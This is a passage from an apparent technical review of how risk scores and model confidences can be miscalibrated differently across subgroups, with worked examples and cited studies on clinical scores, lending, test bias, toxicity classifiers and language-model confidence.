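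This looks like a constant shift in opposite directions, but the evidence is weak. Both ratios have intervals that include 1. The model's predictions add up to 41 deaths because 41 of the patients it was fitted to had died, so the excess of 5.6 deaths in one group had to match a shortfall of 5.6 in the other. The remaining evidence is a single p-value just under 0.05, which depends on ten deaths among Arab patients. Ryder and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and ask for external replication.

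The shift may not apply to every kind of patient either. Among those with C-reactive protein above 50 mg/L, none of the 15 Jewish patients died but 4 of the 17 Arab patients did. Among those with lower values, Jewish patients had the higher mortality.

### Kidney failure in white and South Asian patients

The kidney failure risk equation predicts whether a patient with chronic kidney disease will need dialysis or a transplant within five years. Maher, Teece and colleagues (2023), in *Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease*, tested it on patients from general practices in the English Midlands. The equation was derived from other patients' data, so its errors would not necessarily cancel out in this sample.

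| Measure (95% interval) | White patients (27,017) | South Asian patients (2,728) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.74) | 0.98 (0.79 to 1.17) |
| Calibration intercept | −0.39 (−0.56 to −0.23) | +0.11 (−0.16 to 0.37) |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.18) | 0.84 (0.69 to 1.00) |

The intercepts have opposite signs and differ by 0.50. The standard error of this difference, calculated from the published intervals, is about 0.16, so calibration almost certainly differs between the groups. The reversal is unproven, though, because the South Asian intercept is only 0.8 standard errors from zero and the group's observed-to-expected ratio suggests slight overprediction instead. The equation clearly overpredicted risk for white patients and was about right on average for South Asian patients, although the South Asian slope suggests that its predictions were somewhat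 too extreme.

A single correction for everybody would probably create a reversal here. Kidney failure occurred in 290 white patients and 104 South Asian patients. Based on the ratios in the table, the equation had predicted roughly 465 and 106, if we ignore patients who left the study early. Multiplying every risk by 0.69 would make the totals agree, but the observed-to-expected ratio would then be about 0.90 for white patients and 1.42 for South Asian patients. This matters in practice because English guidelines recommend a version of the equation that was recalibrated without taking ethnicity into account.

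### A decision model and two other audits

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) provides much stronger evidence for a reversal. Khan and Misri tested Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options, on 1,065 synthetic questions. The score is the model's confidence in its answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is right, so a positive gap means the model is right more often than its confidence implies.

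| Type of question | Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among 3 to 5 options | 681 | 0.633 | 0.687 | +0.054 |
| Choice among 11 or more options | 270 | 0.947 | 0.722 | −0.225 |
| Rating with 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 0.667 | 0.584 | −0.083 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 0.843 | 0.960 | +0.117 |

The gaps in the two large groups are about 3 and 8 standard errors from zero, which easily meets the standard for a reversal. The errors in the two small groups were within the range that chance could produce. Weighted by the number of questions, the four gaps sum to only −0.027. (A language model wrote and labelled the questions, so "right" means that Laya agreed with that model.)

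Khan and Misri contrast the pooled ECE of 0.073 with 0.143, the plain average of the four groups' ECEs. That comparison exaggerates the cancellation, because it gives the 25 yes-or-no questions as much weight as the 681 in the largest group. Weighted by the number of questions, the average is 0.107. If all groups use the same bins, the pooled ECE can never exceed this weighted average, and the two are equal only when no bin contains gaps of opposite sign. The shortfall of the pooled ECE from the weighted average therefore measures how much error cancels. Here it is 0.034, about a third of the weighted average, and some of that is chance scatter, which also partly cancels when groups are pooled. For the 50 men and 50 women, the weighted average is 0.16 and the pooled ECE is zero, so all of the error cancels.

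The errors cancelled only partially because the two large groups mostly had different confidence scores. Of the 270 questions with many options, 240 had a confidence above 0.8, whereas the average confidence for questions with three to five options was 0.633. Opposite errors at different scores cancel in the overall average, but they fall into different bins, so a pooled diagram can still show them.

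Correcting all confidences in the same way made calibration worse. Khan and Misri fitted one "temperature", a number that makes every confidence more or less extreme, and the pooled ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173. Questions with many options needed much lower confidence, while those with three to five options needed slightly higher.

The direction may also reverse within these groups. Among questions with three to five options, the gap ranged from +0.22 for Japanese texts to −0.15 for Arabic ones. But the multilingual test had only about 27 questions per language, which gives each gap a standard error of about 0.09. With twelve gaps this noisy, the most extreme will look large even if the true gaps are similar.

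*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* reports two further cases. One is a score used to choose patients for extra care, which the study converted into a predicted number of chronic conditions. In synthetic data based on real records, patients had 1.36 conditions on average and the average prediction was 1.35. But the predictions were too low by 0.78 conditions (0.68 to 0.88) in the sickest third of the records and too high by 0.19 to 0.72 in four healthier groups.

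The other case involves two programs that detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. After recalibration, neither had a detectable overall error. But both underpredicted by 23 to 28 percentage points in a group that made up 3% of the images, and overpredicted by 5 to 8 points in another group. A 25-point error in 3% of the images would be canceled overall by an opposite error of less than one point spread across the rest.

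## What makes a score miscalibrated in one stratum

Errors that differ between strata usually come from a few causes in the model or its training data, and each cause gives the calibration curves a typical shape. The table assumes a feature that raises the risk of the outcome. (Mislabelled outcomes and noisy scores can produce some of the same shapes.)

| Cause | Present curve | Absent curve |
|---|---|---|
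| The score omits the feature | Above the diagonal | Below the diagonal |
| The outcome has become more common among Present cases since training | Above the diagonal, bowed | On the diagonal |
| A penalty shrinks the feature's coefficient | Above the diagonal | Below the diagonal |
| The model omits an interaction | Crosses the diagonal | Crosses it in the other direction |

### Omitted features

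A model that omits a feature gives the same score to cases with and without it whenever their other inputs match. Suppose that among cases with the same inputs, half have the feature, and the outcome occurs in 40% of those with it and 20% of those without it. A well-fitted model gives them all a score of 0.30, which is 0.10 too low for cases with the feature and 0.10 too high for those without it. The gaps are smaller if the other inputs help predict the feature. For example, height is correlated with sex, so the scores from a model that includes height but not sex will reflect part of the difference between the sexes.

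Consumer lending provides a real example, because US law forbids lenders to use race or gender in underwriting. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 loans from an online platform. A model that predicted default from the lender's own risk variables, without race or gender, clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Adding race and gender, which the platform had inferred from names and addresses, aligned every group's calibration curve with the diagonal. But it raised the AUROC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who looked only at ranking would have seen almost no reason to add them.

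The lender withheld its own risk score, but Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at any given interest rate, which suggests that the score had the same error. Coots and colleagues could not identify the cause. They mention unequal access to informal financial support as one possibility, in which case race would be a proxy for something that nobody recorded.

Some developers remove group information from a model, hoping to make it fairer. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested this on census records used to predict income. Their standard model did not take the demographic group as an input, and its predicted difference between groups was off by 0.02. When they forced the model's internal representation to have the same distribution in both groups, that error rose to 0.23 and the AUROC fell from 0.89 to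 0.79.

### Grouping loss

The spread of true risk among cases with the same score has a precise measure. Let Q be a case's true risk given the model's inputs, and let C be the outcome frequency among all cases with its score. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* splits the expected Brier score into three parts:

Brier = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The first part is miscalibration. The second is the grouping loss, which is the average variance of the true risk among cases with equal scores. The third is chance variation that no model with these inputs could remove. In the earlier example, where half the cases had a risk of 0.9, half had a risk of 0.1 and all scored 0.5, miscalibration is zero and the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16.

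Nobody can observe the true risk of a single case, but splitting the cases with a given score into regions reveals part of the spread in their true risks. If the cases that score 0.7 split evenly between two regions with outcome rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.1² = 0.01. *Beyond calibration* uses half of the data to find such regions with a decision tree and the other half to measure their outcome rates.

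Drawing a reliability diagram for each stratum divides cases with the same score into groups chosen in advance. If the curves for two strata differ at a given score, the true risk varies among cases with that score. The risk may still vary with some other feature even if the curves coincide.

Strictly, grouping loss covers only differences that the model's inputs could explain. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* has a separate term for all other differences. A better model with the same inputs could remove the grouping loss, but accounting for the other differences would require new data.

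*Beyond calibration* found grouping loss mainly on unfamiliar data. After recalibration, the image classifier ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated overall on paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, but it was strongly overconfident in one part of that data and underconfident in the other. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers showed little or no grouping loss. A language model that judged the topic of questions showed grouping loss on topics missing from its training, but not on familiar ones.

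### A different base rate

A model trained where an outcome is rare may underpredict where the outcome is common. Let π be the base rate in the training data, meaning the share of all cases with the outcome. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome for a case with inputs x are

P(Y=1 | x)/P(Y=0 | x) = [π/(1−π)] · [P(x | Y=1)/P(x | Y=0)].

Suppose the base rate in one stratum changes to π′, but cases with the outcome still have the same distribution of inputs as before, and so do cases without it. Only the first factor changes, so if the score was calibrated in that stratum before,

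logit(true risk) = logit(S) + logit(π′) − logit(π).

If the base rate rises from 10% (odds of 1/9) to 25% (odds of 1/3), all the odds triple, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. A score of 0.10 then corresponds to a risk of 0.25, a score of 0.50 to 0.75, and a score of 0.90 to 0.96. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes, the error is the same size everywhere in log-odds but not in probability. The gap between risk and score is largest at a score of 0.37, where it reaches 0.27, and shrinks to zero at both ends of the scale, so the calibration curve bows above the diagonal.

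Parikh and colleagues describe how a score can become miscalibrated in only one group. New diagnostic criteria may fit one group better than the old ones did, or a change in behaviour may affect women but not men. Researchers can also cause the miscalibration by discarding some of one group's positive cases when they build a data set.

A score can be calibrated in strata with different base rates. A stratum may have a rate of 25% because its patients are older, and a model that knows their ages will already have given them higher scores. Adding 1.10 to the log-odds would then make the scores too high. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which presents a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive, uses this kind of correction to adapt scores to each hospital's resistance rate. It states that the correction assumes the inputs have the same distribution at every hospital,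 both among resistant infections and among susceptible ones.

### What logistic regression guarantees

Logistic regression matches predicted and observed totals in every stratum whose feature it includes, at least on the data used to fit it. The model sets logit(pᵢ) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ for case i and chooses the coefficients that maximize the log-likelihood,

ℓ = Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

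A small change in βⱼ changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ. The derivative of ℓ is therefore

∂ℓ/∂βⱼ = Σᵢ [yᵢ/pᵢ − (1 − yᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ)] · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ.

At the maximum it is zero, which gives the score equation:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ = 0.

("Score" here is the statistical term for this derivative, not a risk score.) For the intercept, x is 1 for every case, so the predicted total equals the number of outcomes that occurred. For the feature, x is 1 for Present cases and 0 for Absent ones, so the two totals also match among Present cases. They must then match among Absent cases too, so the mean signed gap is zero in both strata.

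*The Balance Property* (2026) shows that this agreement depends on using log-odds, and that regressions with another link function, such as the probit, generally lack it. The agreement also holds only for averages, a property that *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls multiaccuracy and describes as considerably weaker than calibration at each score.

More flexible models may be better or worse calibrated within subgroups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a large enough network is nearly calibrated, at each score, in every group that a much smaller network could identify. The proof assumes that training brings the loss close to its minimum, which may not happen in practice. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a random forest was often more accurate than a linear model but could have larger errors in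 subgroups. Omitting the group indicators increased the linear model's subgroup errors.

A mean signed gap near zero on the fitting data is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Suppose everyone in a stratum of 100 cases has a true risk of 0.30, but 35 of them happen to have the outcome. A logistic regression that includes the feature will predict an average of 0.35 and show a mean signed gap of zero. It will overpredict by 0.05 on average for new cases from the same stratum, and detecting this error requires cases outside the fitting data.

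### Penalties

Developers often penalize large coefficients, because a model with many predictors and few outcomes otherwise fits chance patterns. Ridge regression maximizes ℓ − λΣβⱼ², usually without a penalty on the intercept. Setting the derivative to zero now gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ = 2λβⱼ.

If the feature raises the risk, its β is positive, and the penalty makes the model underpredict the number of outcomes among Present cases by 2λβ. The intercept keeps the total number of predicted outcomes equal to the number observed, so the model overpredicts by 2λβ among Absent cases. These errors are reversed if the feature lowers the risk.

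Regularization can shrink the effect of a rare feature much more than that of a common one. Suppose the feature is the only predictor, 40% of Present and 20% of Absent cases have the outcome, and λ is 22. With 1,000 cases in each stratum, the model predicts 0.37 for Present and 0.23 for Absent. With 100 Present and 1,900 Absent cases, it predicts 0.26 and 0.21, so almost three quarters of the real difference disappears. Many programs first rescale the predictors to a common spread, which reduces the extra shrinkage for rare features.

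The lasso penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) proves that, with this penalty, if the model has a term for a group, the group's share of all cases multiplied by the size of its mean signed gap cannot exceed the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the cases could still have a gap of 0.20.

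Shrinking all the coefficients also pulls the scores toward the average, which raises the calibration slope on the fitting data above 1. In *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer–Lemeshow test*, Ebrahim (2026) fitted a ridge regression to 62 measurements of 196 eyes, half of them with glaucoma, and found a slope of 2.43. Ebrahim also fitted a model of the correct form to simulated samples of 400 cases with 100 predictors. The best penalty tried reduced the average error of the probabilities from 0.186 to 0.133, but the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares observed and expected outcomes in ten risk groups, rejected the penalized model in 99% of samples.

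Those results describe the fit to the data used to estimate the coefficients. Without a penalty, the coefficients tend to be too large for new cases, so a well-chosen penalty can improve calibration on new data while making it look worse on the fitting data. On the fitting data, the gap of 2λβ with a penalty and the zero gap without one both follow from the estimation method, so neither shows how the score will perform on new cases.

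### Missing interactions

A model can include a feature and still be wrong in both strata if the feature changes the effect of another predictor. Suppose long queries are riskier than short ones only when the feature is Present. The data have 100 queries of each kind, and a logistic regression includes terms for the feature and for length but not for their interaction.

| Queries | Observed frequency | Score | Signed gap |
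|---|---|---|---|
| Present, short | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Present, long | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Absent, short | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Absent, long | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

In each stratum, every score differs by 0.10 from the outcome rate among queries with that score. The calibration slope is 2.1 in the Present stratum, where the scores are too close together, and 0 in the Absent stratum, where all queries should have the same score. Predicted and observed totals still agree among Present, Absent, short and long queries, as the score equations require. The pooled diagram is also perfect, because 30% of all queries that score 0.30 have the outcome, as do 50% of those that score 0.50.

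No pooled test could detect this error, and milder versions are also hard to detect. In Ebrahim's simulations with 500 cases and five predictors, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test on an unpenalized regression detected an omitted interaction in 13% of samples when its coefficient was 0.5 and in 33% when it was 1. Comparing the slopes of the two strata is a more direct test when the analyst suspects a particular feature is involved.

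### Why one recalibration map is not enough

A recalibration map replaces each score with a new value, and cases with equal scores get the same new value. If a score of 0.30 means a risk of 0.40 for Present cases and 0.20 for Absent ones, the signed gaps between risk and score in the two strata will differ by 0.20 whatever the new value is. The map can make one gap zero or split the error between them. In the decomposition of the Brier score, recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term, and the grouping loss stays the same.

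*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* distinguishes two reasons for a calibration gap between groups. One group may be concentrated at scores where the model errs for everyone, or the model may err differently for cases that are otherwise alike. In the first situation, the two groups' calibration curves deviate from the diagonal together, so a single recalibration map can correct both. Comparing the groups' averages cannot separate the two situations, but comparing their curves at equal scores helps.

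In one example from content moderation, a pooled map changes nothing. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) tested a classifier of toxic comments that had an overall ECE of 0.013. In eight groups of comments that mention an identity, such as Muslim or female, the ECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.144. The best single temperature was 1.0, which leaves every score unchanged.

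These groups held only 83 to 566 comments, and the smallest had the highest ECE, so noise probably explains part of the disparity. Noise is less likely to explain what happened when Surana gave rare groups more weight in training. ECE on the same 276 comments that mention white people exceeded ECE on comments mentioning no identity by 0.077 before the change and by 0.232 after it. The best temperature was again 1.0.

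Recalibration can also fail in a stratum that is missing from the recalibration data. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), a temperature tuned on familiar subtypes of image classes lowered their ECE from 2.5% to 1.4% on one data set, but it lowered the ECE for subtypes absent from training only from 21.7% to 17.8%. Tuning the temperature on the unseen subtypes themselves closed most of the gap. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) also calibrates language models' confidence separately in each subgroup.

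### When even the best model differs between groups

Some differences in calibration would remain even with unlimited data and the best possible model. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use causal diagrams to work out when this happens. For each setting, they consider the best model that uses group membership and the best model that doesn't.

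| How the groups differ | Best model that ignores the group | Best model that uses the group |
|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, same risk at equal inputs (covariate shift) | Calibrated in each group | Calibrated in each group |
| Same distribution of inputs, different risk at equal inputs (outcome shift) | Generally miscalibrated | Calibrated in each group |
| Different base rates, same inputs given the outcome (label shift) | Generally miscalibrated | Calibrated in each group |
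| Same base rate, different inputs given the outcome (presentation shift) | Generally miscalibrated | Calibrated in each group |

A model that ignores the group can be relied on to be calibrated in every group only if people with the same inputs have the same risk in each group, or if the inputs identify the group almost perfectly. In the second case, the model can behave as if it knew the group. Simulations with 50,000 training cases per setting agreed with the theory.

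Biased selection of the training data can miscalibrate a model even if it includes group membership as a predictor. In one simulation, cases without the outcome entered the training data with probability 0.8, while cases with the outcome entered with probability 0.5 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The best model for the selected data would underestimate the odds by a factor of 1.6 in the first group and 3.2 in the second, so a score of 0.20 would mean a true risk of 0.29 in the first and 0.44 in the second. A check on held-out cases would miss this if the same process had selected them. If selection had depended on the outcome alone, the model's odds would still have been wrong, but by the same factor in both groups.

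Pfohl and colleagues also propose tests of conditional independence, which are tests of whether the group still matters once some other variable is held fixed. The analyst weights every case in the population by its estimated probability of belonging to the group, given that variable, so that the weighted population has the same distribution of the variable as the group. The analyst then compares a performance measure, such as the log loss, between the weighted population and the group, and computes a bootstrap interval for the difference.

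The meaning of a difference in risk between groups depends on which variable is held fixed. If it is the full set of inputs, people with the same inputs have different risks depending on their group, so even the best model that ignores the group would generally be miscalibrated in some group. If it is the score, people in different groups have different risks at the same score.

A model can pass these tests and still be poor. Under covariate shift, even a very poor model passes the test based on inputs if it ignores the group, because it is equally poor for everyone with the same inputs. A score that is wrong by the same amount in every group passes the test based on scores. The analyst therefore also needs to check calibration.

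On census records from California, models that ignored race and ethnicity had only minor miscalibration. When they predicted who had public health insurance, equal scores still corresponded to different risks for nearly every racial and ethnic group. When they predicted who earned more than $50,000, there was evidence of such differences only for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who were combined into the smallest group, about 1% of the records. Adding race and ethnicity as a predictor did not correct that error, but fitting a separate model to each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group had few cases, much as a penalty can suppress the effect of a rare feature.

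## When miscalibration can pass for a feature effect

An analyst can use a risk score in two ways to ask whether a feature goes with higher risk. One is to compare the average predicted risk of Present and Absent cases. The other is to compare how often the outcome occurs among Present and Absent cases that have the same score. Either comparison can suggest a feature effect that doesn't exist. The first goes wrong when the score's average error differs between the strata, while the second can go wrong even when the average error is zero in both. (Here, "feature effect" means a predictive difference unless the word "causal" comes with it.)

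### Comparing predicted risks

Let o be a stratum's observed outcome rate, p its mean score and g = o − p its mean signed gap. Then p = o − g in each stratum, and subtracting Absent from Present gives

p_Present − p_Absent = (o_Present − o_Absent) − (g_Present − g_Absent).

The error in the predicted difference equals the difference between the two gaps. The observed difference is 0.10 in the first three rows below and zero in the last.

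| Observed rates (Present, Absent) | Signed gaps | Mean scores | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.25 | +0.05, +0.05 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.35, 0.25 | −0.05, +0.05 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.35, 0.25 | +0.05, −0.05 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.30, 0.30 | −0.05, +0.05 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.10 |

The first score is too low for everybody, but the gaps are equal and cancel, so the difference is still correct. Opposite gaps double the difference in the second row, hide it in the third, and create a difference of 0.10 in the fourth, where the true difference is zero.

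If the gap is the same in every bin, all eight strata in the table have an ECE of 0.05, so only the direction of the errors separates the correct predicted difference from the invented one. ECE does set a limit, though. Since it is at least as large as the mean signed gap, the predicted difference can't be off by more than the two ECEs added together. For the worked example, that limit is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. The predicted difference was 0.17, so at least 0.11 of it had to be present in the outcomes. (The actual error was 0.028.)

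An analyst who knows the outcomes can skip the predictions and compare the observed rates directly. In the worked example, the rates differ by 0.142, with a 95% interval from 0.103 to 0.181. Miscalibration can't affect this difference, because it is calculated without the score.

Predictions are useful when most cases have no recorded outcome. Suppose a company has scored a million queries, and people have checked the answers to 2,000 of them. The analyst can take the predicted difference from the million and add the difference between the gaps in the 2,000. With the worked example's numbers, this again gives 0.17 − 0.028 = 0.142, but with a standard error of 0.017 instead of 0.020. Checking about 30% more queries would reduce the standard error by a similar amount. The method depends on the checked queries being a random sample of each stratum.

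### Comparing outcomes at equal scores

If Present cases with a score of 0.40 have the outcome more often than Absent cases with that score, the feature may add a risk that the score misses, for example because the model omits the feature. Sampling noise and penalised fitting can produce the same pattern, as can five artefacts that arise more from the design of the comparison than from the feature.

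### Wide shared bins

Few data sets have enough cases with exactly the same score, so analysts compare cases in the same bin. Suppose a score is calibrated in both strata and a bin runs from 0.2 to 0.6. If the mean score in that bin is 0.5 for Present cases and 0.3 for Absent cases, the outcome will occur in about 50% of the Present cases and 30% of the Absent cases. The feature seems to add 0.20 to the risk, although at any single score the risk is the same with and without it. A diagram that plots both points at the centre of the bin, 0.4, would make the score look miscalibrated in opposite directions, with Present 0.10 above the diagonal and Absent 0.10 below.

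The decomposition above also holds inside a bin, where the difference in observed frequency is the difference in mean score plus the difference in signed gap (here 0.20 + 0). Comparing signed gaps instead of frequencies therefore removes the artefact, provided the score is calibrated.

Signed gaps can also mislead when the score is miscalibrated in the same way for everyone. Suppose that in both strata a score of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of 0.45 and a score of 0.3 to a risk of 0.35. In the same wide bin, the Present gap would be about −0.05 and the Absent gap about +0.05, even though both strata follow the same calibration curve. Narrower bins help in both situations. If the score is calibrated in both strata, the apparent difference can't exceed the width of the bin.

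### Noisy scores

Some scores would change if someone computed them again. A language model that samples its answers might give the same query a risk of 0.35 on one run and 0.45 on the next, and a blood pressure reading varies from one visit to another. Suppose the score S is the true risk T plus random noise that averages zero. Its reliability r is the share of the variance of S within a stratum that comes from T. In a stratum with mean m, the expected true risk at score s is then

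E[T | S=s] = m + r(s − m) = r·s + (1 − r)·m,

if the relation is linear. This is regression to the mean: a case with an unusually high score has probably had some upward noise, so its true risk is closer to the average of its stratum. Two strata with different means regress toward different values. With the same reliability in both, the expected true risks at any given score differ by

(1 − r)(m_Present − m_Absent).

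If the score's reliability is 0.8 and the mean risk is 0.5 for Present cases and 0.3 for Absent ones, then at a score of 0.40 the expected true risk is 0.42 for Present cases and 0.38 for Absent ones. This gap of 0.04 is the same at every score. The feature does improve prediction, because it helps to predict whether noise raised or lowered the score. But cases with equal true risk have the outcome equally often with or without the feature.

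The two calibration curves are parallel lines with a slope of 0.8, and each crosses the diagonal at its own stratum's mean. Between 0.3 and 0.5, the Present curve lies above the diagonal and the Absent curve below it, which looks like a reversal. The mean signed gap is still zero in both strata, so comparing average predicted risks gives the correct difference of 0.20, while comparing the curves between 0.3 and 0.5 is misleading.

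Psychologists encountered this problem when they studied whether tests are biased against minorities. Cleary's 1968 method counts a test as biased if a single regression line for everyone systematically mispredicts how well minority candidates do later. Linn and Werts pointed out in 1971 that an unreliable test can produce such errors by itself. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* credits them and Darlington with identifying shortcomings of the regression approach.

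The artefact appears even when the test is fair. Reilly (1973), in *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies*, concluded that when a test predicts a parallel form of itself, the groups' regression lines should still have equal slopes and unequal intercepts. Suppose two groups average 60 and 50 points on an exam with a reliability of 0.9, and everyone then takes a second version. Among those who scored 55 the first time, the first group will average 55.5 and the second group 54.5, so the exam seems to overpredict for the group with the lower average.

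Most studies of employment tests reported a gap in that direction for minority applicants. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing*, ran simulations with more than three million combinations of conditions, and argue that such intercept differences could be artefacts. They also argue that studies tend to miss differences in slope. By their calculation, one study with 17,020 White and 1,212 African American workers had only about a 10% chance of detecting a slope difference of the size it observed. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, report both kinds of difference in college admissions data, while other psychologists still maintain that the bias is small and mostly consists of overprediction for underrepresented groups. Unreliability can explain a gap of this kind, but whether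 it does depends on the data.

Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2024), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, studied Dutch schools, where primary school teachers recommend a secondary school track for each child. Among 148,019 pupils, those with richer parents received higher recommendations than poorer pupils with the same test scores. An increase of one standard deviation in parental income was associated with a 2.8 percentage point higher chance of being recommended for the college track or above. Noise in the test scores explained 35% to 43% of that gap, depending on the method, which leaves 1.6 to 1.8 points. The remainder isn't necessarily bias, since teachers also consider motivation and behaviour in class.

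Van Huizen and colleagues' formula is the one above multiplied by how much the outcome rises per unit of true ability. They show that shrinking test scores toward the overall average leaves the false gap unchanged. Recalibrating a risk score on pooled data doesn't remove the gap either.

Scoring each case several times and averaging the scores reduces a gap caused by noise. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, averaging four independent runs raises reliability to 0.94 and shrinks the gap from 0.040 to 0.012. A gap not caused by noise would stay about the same. But the extra runs must repeat the noisy step. If the noise comes from a single blood pressure reading, running the model four times on that reading won't reduce it, and someone has to take the patient's blood pressure again.

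### Outcome labels that err differently

The recorded outcome may be wrong more often in one subgroup. Suppose that, among comments with a certain score, 30% of the plain ones and 30% of the sarcastic ones break a site's rules. Moderators catch 90% of the violations in plain comments but only 60% in sarcastic ones. Their labels then show violation rates of 27% for plain comments and 18% for sarcastic ones, so sarcasm seems to lower the risk by nine percentage points.

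A model trained on these labels will learn the same mistake. It can assign 0.27 to the plain comments and 0.18 to the sarcastic ones, and a reliability diagram drawn with the same moderators' labels will show perfect calibration in both strata, as the error can't be detected by any check against those labels.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial algorithm that chooses patients for an extra-care programme. The programme is meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost. The data came from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

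| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with equal scores had nearly the same costs, so the score passed a stratified check on the outcome it was built to predict. It failed the same check for illness, because Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients there. The results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Unequal access to care is one likely explanation for the lower costs.

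Here the label error hid a difference instead of creating one. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. In new models they trained on their own data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

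The natural check is a second measure of the outcome with different sources of error. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) recommends measurement models, which treat several recorded outcomes as imperfect measures of one true outcome. These models assume that errors in the recorded outcomes are independent given the true outcome, and they allow the size of the errors to differ between groups.

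The simplest version needs only a second team of moderators. If the first team had caught 90% of the violations that the second finds in plain comments and 60% of those it finds in sarcastic ones, dividing the recorded rates by these shares gives 0.27/0.9 = 0.30 for plain comments and 0.18/0.6 = 0.30 for sarcastic ones, so the apparent effect of sarcasm disappears. This works only if neither team flags harmless comments and the two don't tend to miss the same violations. The second condition is doubtful here because sarcasm may well fool both teams.

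Treatment can make a medical risk score look miscalibrated even when every record is accurate. If doctors treat the patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of them will have the event, and the score will seem to overpredict. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) simulates a treatment that cuts the risk by 90% and that one subgroup receives more often than equally sick patients elsewhere. In the simulation, patients whose risk without treatment is 0.40 receive it 77% of the time in the subgroup and 40% outside it. About 12% of these patients in the subgroup then have the event, compared with 26% outside it. A score of 0.40 is right for the untreated risk, but it seems to overpredict by 0.28 in the subgroup and 0.14 outside it.

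Neher and Wolfson therefore compare the score with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. The estimate combines a model of the outcome with a model of who receives treatment, and it is consistent if either model is correct. It also requires the data to include whatever influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome.

### Strata defined by the outcome

Splitting cases by the outcome itself makes even a perfectly calibrated score look miscalibrated. For example, such a score might give half the cases a risk of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Among the cases that have the outcome, four fifths scored 0.8, so the mean score is 0.68. The observed frequency is 1 by definition, so the signed gap is +0.32, which looks like underprediction. Among the cases without the outcome, the mean score is 0.32 and the observed frequency is 0, so the gap is −0.32, which looks like overprediction.

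*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports calibration in strata close to this kind. (This is not the Hu who wrote about the meaning of calibration.) In this benchmark, language models decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful and half benign. The score is a model's confidence in its own verdict, and the outcome is whether the verdict is right. The verdict and whether the text is harmful together determine the outcome.

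| Model | Texts | Share judged correctly | ECE | Share correct minus the model's mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 0.923 | 0.030 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Benign | 0.152 | 0.730 | −0.75 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Harmful | 0.459 | 0.310 | −0.35 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Benign | 0.902 | 0.063 | +0.10 |

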